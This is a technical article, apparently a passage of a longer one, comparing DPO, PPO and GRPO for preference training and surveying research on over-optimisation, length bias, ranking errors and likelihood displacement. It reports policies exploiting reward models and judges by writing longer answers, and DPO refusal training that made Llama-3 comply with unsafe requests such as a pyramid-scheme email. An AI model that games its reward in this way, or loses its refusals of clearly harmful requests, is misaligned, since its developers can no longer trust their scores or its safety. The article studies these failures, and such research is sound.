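|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
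| PPO, after the same extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The DPO loss is the same in every DPO row, but the share of safe answers ranges from 55.4% to 99.9%. Extra SFT made the dataset's answers more typical of the reference model, and this alone raised the share of safe answers by 16 percentage points. Removing pairs of two unsafe answers improved both scores, presumably because the chosen answer in such a pair is still unsafe. Removing pairs of two safe answers raised safety again but greatly reduced helpfulness, since those pairs taught the model to be helpful.

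In the iterative version, the model wrote new answers, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the model on the labelled answers. The latest model then became the reference model for the next round. The model's safety matched PPO's after two rounds, but its helpfulness stayed well below PPO's, and the reason is unclear from the experiment.

DPO did much worse on CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems. The model could write 1,000 programs for each problem and submit ten that passed the public tests. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. The labels were almost perfect, since they came from running the programs against tests, so Xu and colleagues concluded that DPO falls short on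 hard tasks even with good labels. Later results on mathematics suggest that conclusion is too broad.

### The same labels for both methods

One method can score higher than another simply because it has better data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed part of this problem by giving both methods the same labelled pairs and drawing PPO's prompts from the same dataset. They started both methods from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after SFT and averaged the resulting models' scores on 11 benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics and programming to truthfulness and safety.

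PPO came out ahead on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The individual skills moved more than the average suggests:

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Programming | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |

The safety figure comes almost entirely from one dataset, the 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Training on those votes with DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO scored an average of 0.2 points higher than PPO on safety.

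The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Three datasets left the model worse than it started. The best was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, which beat collections of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts eight times its size. These results support Lambert's expectation that changing the data usually affects results more than changing the loss.

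PPO can also use a bigger reward model, an option that offline DPO lacks. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO's average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%. The bigger model improved scores on the other benchmarks very little. The pattern was similar on the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where DPO scored 64.1, PPO scored 64.9, and PPO with the largest reward model scored 65.8.

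Even with equal labels, PPO had the benefit of online training, so the 0.7-point difference combines the effect of the algorithm with that of fresh data.

### Separating the loss from fresh data

Running DPO on fresh data as well can separate the two effects. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They varied how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights. In offline DPO, it kept its original weights throughout. In fully online DPO, it received new weights after every update, and in the semi-online versions after every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

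For comparison, they ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online relative of PPO that needs no value model. GRPO generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and for chat. In mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and the researchers paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one for DPO. They skipped problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. For chat, they used prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT, and paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

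The mathematics columns below give accuracy in per cent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, here GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
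| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Moving from online DPO to GRPO lowered Math500 by 0.6 points and AlpacaEval by 8, but raised Arena-Hard by 4. Fresh data made a larger difference than the choice of loss on every benchmark, and neither loss was consistently better. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over all pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and adding the GRPO loss to that average. Neither changed the maths results much.

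The offline runs had an advantage over most, because their answers came from the same model that DPO was about to train. The 5-point gap on Math500 therefore measures only the effect of using old data. An offline run on a public dataset usually also loses performance because the model being trained didn't write the answers, as in the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of freshness, because some of the DPO runs also updated the reference model along with the generating model. All runs started from the same model, so other models may behave differently. Still, the mathematics results weaken the claim that DPO can't handle hard tasks with checkable answers. One likely reason for the different outcome is how the researchers treated problems the model couldn't solve. When none of the model's own programs solved an APPS problem, Xu and colleagues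 took the chosen answer from the dataset, so even the iterative version trained on some answers the model hadn't written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. Their models also received fresh answers much more often, and programming may be harder for DPO than mathematics.

There is a theoretical reason to expect fresh data to help. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a proof by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if their data cover the answers of every policy they might arrive at. Online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers, because its own samples expose any faults.

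Like HyPO, online DPO has to generate text during training, and it also needs something to label that text, usually a reward model or a checking program. The semi-online results show that the generating model can lag behind the one being trained without hurting results much, so many machines can write answers in parallel between refreshes while training continues. But in the chat experiments, 100 updates between refreshes made training too unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues also report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting.

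### Over-optimisation

The KL term in RLHF is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy, and then optimised answers against the proxy. Pushing the proxy's score too high can lower the gold score, and they found that the relationship follows a smooth curve that depends on the proxy's size.

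Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. Besides DPO, they tried IPO and SLiC, a variant that stops widening a margin once it reaches a target. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell.

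With a small beta, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and stayed closer to the reference model, which fits the argument for giving the margin a finite target.

The researchers fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

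R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the win rate, used in place of the gold score, and a and b are constants fitted to the data (b is unrelated to DPO's beta). When a and b are positive, the curve rises from zero, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula did. The data are therefore stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this particular formula.

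A developer can't find the peak by watching the training loss. In the same experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly correlated much with the win rate. IPO runs showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Finding the best checkpoint therefore requires testing the policy's answers during training. A team that trains a DPO baseline for one full pass and reports the last checkpoint may report a worse score than the same run had reached a quarter of the way through.

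Online training can over-optimise too. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, chat scores rose but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together largely avoided this. The resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and slightly higher on chat than the model trained only on chat.

### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest features for a policy to exploit. Raters tend to prefer long answers, so the chosen answers in a dataset are often the longer ones, and DPO can widen the margin by favouring length itself. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and others in which DPO models wrote ever longer answers as training went on, although true quality stopped improving at some point.

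An example from the 2023 dialogue experiment shows how a judge can reward length. When asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the DPO model wrote a long, repetitive answer that dated the movement from the 1950s to the 1980s and ran until it hit the length limit. The dataset's chosen answer briefly asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 preferred the DPO answer because it gave more detail. The prompt for the dialogue comparisons asked only which answer was more helpful and didn't mention conciseness. Some of DPO's success in dialogue may therefore come from length, though a single example can't show how much.

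In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line between the length of an answer and its log-ratio to see how far length explains what DPO learns. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratio for smaller models and for models held closer to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one held close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. A penalty on length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse, so length is evidently only one of the features that DPO can exploit.

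Fresh data doesn't remove the length bias either, because a reward model can share it. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's preference for long answers. The researchers chose their final checkpoints by length-adjusted reward and reported AlpacaEval scores that also correct for length. In the mathematics experiments, where a program checked only the final answer, answers could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed frozen, and accuracy fell too.

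### DPO in model training today

Offline DPO spread first among open models. Besides Zephyr and Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues name Mistral's Mixtral-Instruct as a strong model trained with it. For a small team, PPO might have added a fraction of a point on average, which hardly justified training a reward model and a value model and doing a lot of tuning.

Reinforcement learning has since become much more important for models that reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek used GRPO on a large scale to train its R1 model, and many developers followed. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, called DPO and GRPO together the "gold standard" for this stage of training. This was a passing remark rather than a survey of what developers do, but it fits the experimental results, in which DPO remains competitive as long as the model regularly supplies new answers to learn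 from.

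## When DPO gets the order of the answers wrong

Fresh data and accurate labels improve DPO's results, but they don't guarantee that the model will favour the better answer in a pair. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which DPO makes the best of three answers the least likely, even though the labels are sound and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. A reference model that strongly favours the rejected answer can also lead to the wrong order, and researchers have measured this effect in real language models.

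### Three answers and one parameter

The example has one prompt and three possible answers, with true rewards of 2 (the best answer), 1 (the middle one) and 0 (the worst). The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, so its average reward is 1. Training can change only a single number, θ, which sets all three probabilities:

π(best) = e^(−θ) / Z, π(middle) = e^θ / Z, π(worst) = 1 / Z

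Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The most likely answer is the best one when θ is negative and the middle one when θ is positive.

Gopalan and colleagues generated preferences with the Bradley–Terry model and tried two mixes of comparisons. The uneven mix had 5 comparisons of the best answer with the middle one, 5 of the best with the worst, and 50 of the middle with the worst. The even mix had 10 of each. They ran DPO, IPO, DPOP (a variant that penalises the policy for making chosen answers less likely) and their own method, AuxDPO.

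| Comparisons | Method | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.97 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | DPOP | 0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.97 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 10 of each | DPO | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
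| 10 of each | IPO | −0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 1.03 |
| 10 of each | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |

DPO made the best answer less likely than the worst one when trained on the uneven mix, and the average reward fell below the starting policy's. With the even mix, it made the best answer the most likely and the average reward rose. IPO and DPOP also changed the policy in the wrong direction on the uneven mix, but they changed it less, so the average reward fell less.

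The cause is that no single θ fits all three pairs. DPO's results in the table match a beta of 1, and with that beta, each pair on its own would give a different θ:

| Pair | Chance that the better answer wins | θ that fits this pair exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 88% | −2 |
| Best and middle | 73% | −0.5 |
| Middle and worst | 73% | 1 |

Only a positive θ makes the middle answer more likely than the worst, but a positive θ also makes the best answer less likely. DPO minimises the total loss over all comparisons, so the 50 comparisons of middle with worst outweigh the other ten, and θ settles at 0.40. When every pair is equally common, θ settles at −0.43.

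A policy that could set the three probabilities separately would fit every pair exactly, so the mix of comparisons would make no difference. Gopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this. DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. If the policy can express the true reward, the closest match is the true reward. If it can't, the model is misspecified, and the result depends on which pairs are common in the data. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities.

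Collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data. Better coverage wouldn't help either, because the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time, which easily meets the coverage condition in Song and colleagues' theory.

RLHF avoids the loss of reward in this example if its reward model is accurate. The reward model is a separate network, so the limits on the policy don't distort it. The starting policy has an average reward of 1 and a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well on the RLHF objective must have an average reward of at least 1. But a real reward model is also a finite network, and training it on the same uneven comparisons could result in a similar compromise.

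No policy of the form used in this example can rank all three answers correctly, because putting the best answer above the middle one requires a negative θ, while putting the middle answer above the worst requires a positive θ. Gopalan and colleagues say that AuxDPO maintains the correct order, but it ranks the best answer first and still makes the worst answer more likely than the middle one.

### Adding free variables to the loss

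AuxDPO adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data, so a dataset of n pairs has 2n extra numbers to train alongside the policy. Without any restriction, these numbers could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, to a first approximation.

In the three-answer example, a small change in θ from zero moves probability between the best and middle answers and leaves the worst answer's probability almost unchanged. Adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle answers therefore doesn't affect which way RLHF would move θ. With θ at −0.5 and beta at 1, the implicit rewards of the best, middle and worst answers are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, apart from a shared constant. AuxDPO can add 1.5 to the first two, which gives the true rewards of 2,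 1 and 0. All three pairs then fit exactly, so AuxDPO reaches the same θ with both mixes of comparisons.

AuxDPO's guarantee holds only when beta is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, and a beta of 1 isn't large enough in this example. Solving the RLHF objective exactly gives a θ of about −1, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

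For a large model, enforcing the restriction exactly would take too much computation, so Gopalan and colleagues add a penalty for breaking it, computed batch by batch. They tested the method with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained it on some MMLU-Pro questions and tested it on others, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO needed about 82 gigabytes of memory on most of the graphics processors, compared with 29 for DPO.

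These gains don't establish that misspecification was limiting DPO. The model has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has pairs, so it could probably fit nearly all the training labels, even though it can't give every possible answer an arbitrary probability. The extra numbers may also help in other ways, such as by absorbing a mislabelled pair that the policy would otherwise have to fit. However, the researchers also report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This favours their explanation, because such training restricts the policy much more than training the whole model does.

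### A reference model that favours the rejected answer

A fully flexible policy can also end up with the wrong order if it starts from a reference model that makes the rejected answer much more likely than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40. With beta at 0.1, the margin is zero at the start and the loss is 0.693. For the two answers to become equally likely, the gap of 20 between their log-probabilities has to close, which gives a margin of 2. By then the loss has fallen to 0.127, and the weight on the pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. More than four-fifths of the possible fall in the loss therefore happens while the rejected answer is still more likely.

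Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general rule. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the chosen answer by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). With beta at 0.1, this gives:

| Initial gap in favour of the rejected answer | Loss when the answers become equally likely | Weight at that point |
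|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

A gap of 20 isn't unusual for whole answers. If the chosen answer is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one and each extra token has a probability of 0.5, length alone creates a gap of 21. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs DPO had most trouble reordering were much longer than the easy ones.

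The gradient points the right way throughout, so training can reverse the order with enough steps. But training usually stops when the loss on held-out pairs reaches a minimum, which may happen long before the order reverses.

### Ranking accuracy in early preference-trained models

Chen and colleagues measured how often models give the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. The accuracy usually reported in DPO training logs is instead the share of pairs with a positive margin. In the example above, a policy that moves the two log-probabilities to −55 and −45 has a positive margin but still ranks the pair wrongly.

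The table compares the accuracy of four models from 2023 and early 2024 with an ideal accuracy, the accuracy each would reach if training optimised its objective perfectly on the true preferences. The ideal varies with beta, so the table gives its median over several values of beta. All figures come from the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference comparisons between answers to instructions.

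| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ranking accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal accuracy, not adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The unadjusted scores fall below that partly because chosen answers tend to be longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. After adjusting for length, the models do only slightly better than chance. The low scores aren't specific to DPO, since some of the models were trained with reinforcement learning. All of these models are now old.

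Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margins of pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

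A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in a Pythia-2.8B run, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. An answer with a log-probability of −40 will almost never appear word for word, so its rank relative to another unlikely answer has little direct effect on what users see. The order matters much more for short answers that the model often gives.

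### When the best RLHF policy has the wrong order too

Chen and colleagues also derive what perfect training would do to a single pair. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen answer, the best policy satisfies

π(chosen) / π(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40, and beta is 0.1. If 90% of raters prefer the chosen answer, it ends up about seven times as likely as the rejected one. If only 80% prefer it, the rejected answer stays about 460 times as likely as the chosen one. Both DPO and RLHF have this optimum. The KL term penalises departures from the reference model, so training reverses a strong preference of that model only if the raters are nearly unanimous.

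Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this breaks the link between the two methods. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the best RLHF policy favours the chosen answer in every pair. This requires

log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) > −(reward of chosen − reward of rejected) / β

They argue that when a pair breaks this condition, DPO only improves on the reference model and may stop while the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one.

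The condition correctly identifies when the best RLHF policy favours the rejected answer, but the "only if" part of the claim is doubtful. The formula from Chen and colleagues applies to both DPO and RLHF whichever answer the reference model favours. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also derives the same policy for both, as long as their betas match, and sets no condition on which answer the reference model favours. In their proof, Yang and colleagues show that DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin beyond the RLHF optimum. But that step assumes the chosen answer wins every time, and it applies equally to pairs that meet the condition. The difference they find therefore seems to come from treating each label as certain, a problem that affects DPO with any reference model.

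A developer still can't rely on either objective to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback break the condition for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, with beta at 0.1. Larger reward differences would lower this figure. The average difference divided by beta is only 0.20, so the average difference is 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry gives the chosen answer a 50.5% chance of winning. With differences that small, the figure is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model already favours the rejected answer.

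Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts an amount from the margin of each pair before computing the loss, so the policy has to favour the chosen answer more strongly before the gradient fades. This amount grows as the two answers become less likely under the reference model. If the formula is used as written, the amount is enormous for any answer of ordinary length, so an implementation has to rescale it.

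To test the effect of a bad reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the original reference model, CPO led by much less, 26.6% to 25.1%. This fits the idea that CPO helps most when the reference model is poor, but the two tests used different judges, and fine-tuning on more of the rejected answers also left fewer pairs for preference training.

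Another result suggests that the order of the answers is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler fix that treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected answer. It had a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Even with a flexible policy and a good reference model, one source of error remains in the preferences themselves. Under Bradley–Terry, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Suppose they prefer A to C only 73% of the time. Their order is still consistent, but no scores reproduce all three figures. If all three pairs are equally common, the lowest loss comes from predicting 66% for each of the first two comparisons and 80% for the third.

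Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of inconsistency with triangle-curl. For any three answers, they add up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is always zero when the preferences come from scores, but here each 73% preference has log-odds of 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over random triples of answers. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A bigger network can reduce the error from limited capacity but can't remove the error from triangle-curl. Gopalan and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the preferences follow Bradley–Terry but the policy can't express the rewards.

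Wills and colleagues also identify what a low DPO loss does guarantee. They define contextual preference accuracy as the chance that the policy has moved in the direction of a rater's choice, meaning that it has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's since the start of training. A policy that leaves the ratio unchanged gets half credit. They prove that

best possible accuracy − actual accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

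where the excess loss is the difference between the policy's expected loss on new comparisons and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing 2 points takes an excess loss of 0.0002, so the bound is useful only when the loss is very close to its minimum.

These theorems describe how well a policy predicts preferences, and they don't cover how gradient training behaves in a language model. Wills and colleagues also stress that contextual preference accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers. Like the loss, this accuracy depends only on how the ratio between two answers' probabilities has changed. A policy can also score higher than another by getting the common pairs right, even if it gives the best answer less often. On the uneven mix in the three-answer example, DPO's policy has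 a contextual preference accuracy of 64% and AuxDPO's only 36%, although AuxDPO's policy gives the best answer more than twice as often.

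## Refusal training that lowered refusals

DPO can widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers while moving a model away from the behaviour the chosen answers were meant to train. In the best-known case, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% afterwards.

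### Pairs of two refusals

Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. They closely followed the standard DPO procedure. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model judged whether each answer was a refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a small reward model called PairRM picked the better one. They then ran DPO for one pass over the pairs, with beta set to 0.1.

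The same procedure lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model from Google, from 80.5% to 54.8% on the training prompts, where training should work best. Refusals dropped by similar amounts on the held-out prompts.

Both models had already had safety training, so in over 70% of the pairs they refused in both the chosen and the rejected answer. One prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in one sentence both times, then offered other help in identical words. After DPO, the model wrote the email. The label on such a pair shows which refusal is preferred, but not whether the model should refuse at all. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random, so PairRM's preferences weren't the cause.

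The safety experiment by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, since DPO produced a safer model after they removed pairs in which both answers were safe. But their iterative version of DPO, which used self-generated pairs, made almost every answer safe, so such pairs don't always cause this failure.

The training settings may have made the damage worse. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the largest that still lowered the loss over the run, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the default in the original DPO experiments. They don't give refusal rates for the lower values. With about 370 pairs and batches of 32, one pass is about 12 updates, so the model lost much of its safety training quickly.

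### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers both the DPO loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. In the refusal experiment, that average fell by 48 for Llama and by 59 for Gemma. A fall of 48 divides an answer's probability by about 10²¹. The earlier example of two policies with the same loss shows how this can happen.

When the chosen answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the chosen one, as when a refusal loses probability to a differently worded refusal. They call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers, such as ones that comply with the request. In unlearning, by contrast, the aim is to lower the probability of certain answers.

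Displacement differs from the ranking failures that Chen and colleagues measured. After displacement, the chosen answer is often more likely than the rejected one, but both answers have become unlikely.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, conflicting training examples, small models or the SFT stage. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first used a short SFT stage to teach the models to reply with words such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never", then ran DPO for 100 steps. They repeated the DPO run for up to ten prompts per word pair, leaving out runs in which the loss ever rose.

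| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Fall in probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained, with the same meaning | Tokens that gained, with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
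| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Leading spaces matter because a language model treats "No" and " No" as different tokens. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" could become more likely to say "Yes".

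The table overstates the problem in one respect. Each figure is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so the first number is a peak that may come well after training began. For Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" was about 0.84 higher after 100 steps than before training, even though it fell partway through. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so this case doesn't count as displacement.

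The move to the opposite meaning can also be temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained for "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after 5 steps. After 25 steps, " no" had gained 0.90 and " No" 0.09, so the answer was again negative, but used a different token. A model stopped at step 5 would often have given the opposite answer to the one in the data. The experiment still shows that the chosen token's probability can collapse without long answers or conflicting examples. The chosen token also lost probability in runs without the SFT stage, but most of that probability went to words with the same meaning.

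### Why the opposite answer can gain

Training on a comparison between "No" and "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the last layer of a language model works. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of the two, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, and a token with a higher score relative to the others is more likely.

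DPO raises the score of "No" relative to "Never". One way to do this is to move the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors have only two entries:

- No = (−1, 0.2)
- Never = (−1, −0.2)
- Yes = (1, 0.5)

The first entry separates "Yes" from the two negative answers. "No" and "Never" have the same first entry, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the difference is (0, 0.4). Adding this difference to the hidden vector raises the score of "No" by 0.08 and lowers the score of "Never" by 0.08. It raises the score of "Yes" even more, by 0.2, because "Yes" has the largest second entry.

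A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average, weighted by probability. If "No" has a probability of 0.85, "Never" 0.05 and "Yes" 0.10, the average change is 0.85 × 0.08 − 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.084. The score of "No" rises by slightly less than this, so "No" loses probability. The loss is tiny at first but grows as the step is repeated:

| | Start | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
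|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 84.5% | 71% | 19% |
| Never | 5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Yes | 10% | 11.2% | 28% | 81% |
| Log-probability of No minus that of Never | 2.83 | 2.99 | 4.43 | 7.63 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens at every step, so the DPO loss keeps falling. With beta at 0.1, the margin after 30 steps is only 0.48 and the weight on the gradient is still 0.38, so further training would keep moving the model in the same direction.

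Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model in which training can change each hidden vector and each token vector directly. For one-token answers, the chosen token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more similar its vector is to the rejected token's. The same happens if other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of the difference, meaning the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The tokens whose vectors point furthest in that direction gain the most probability.

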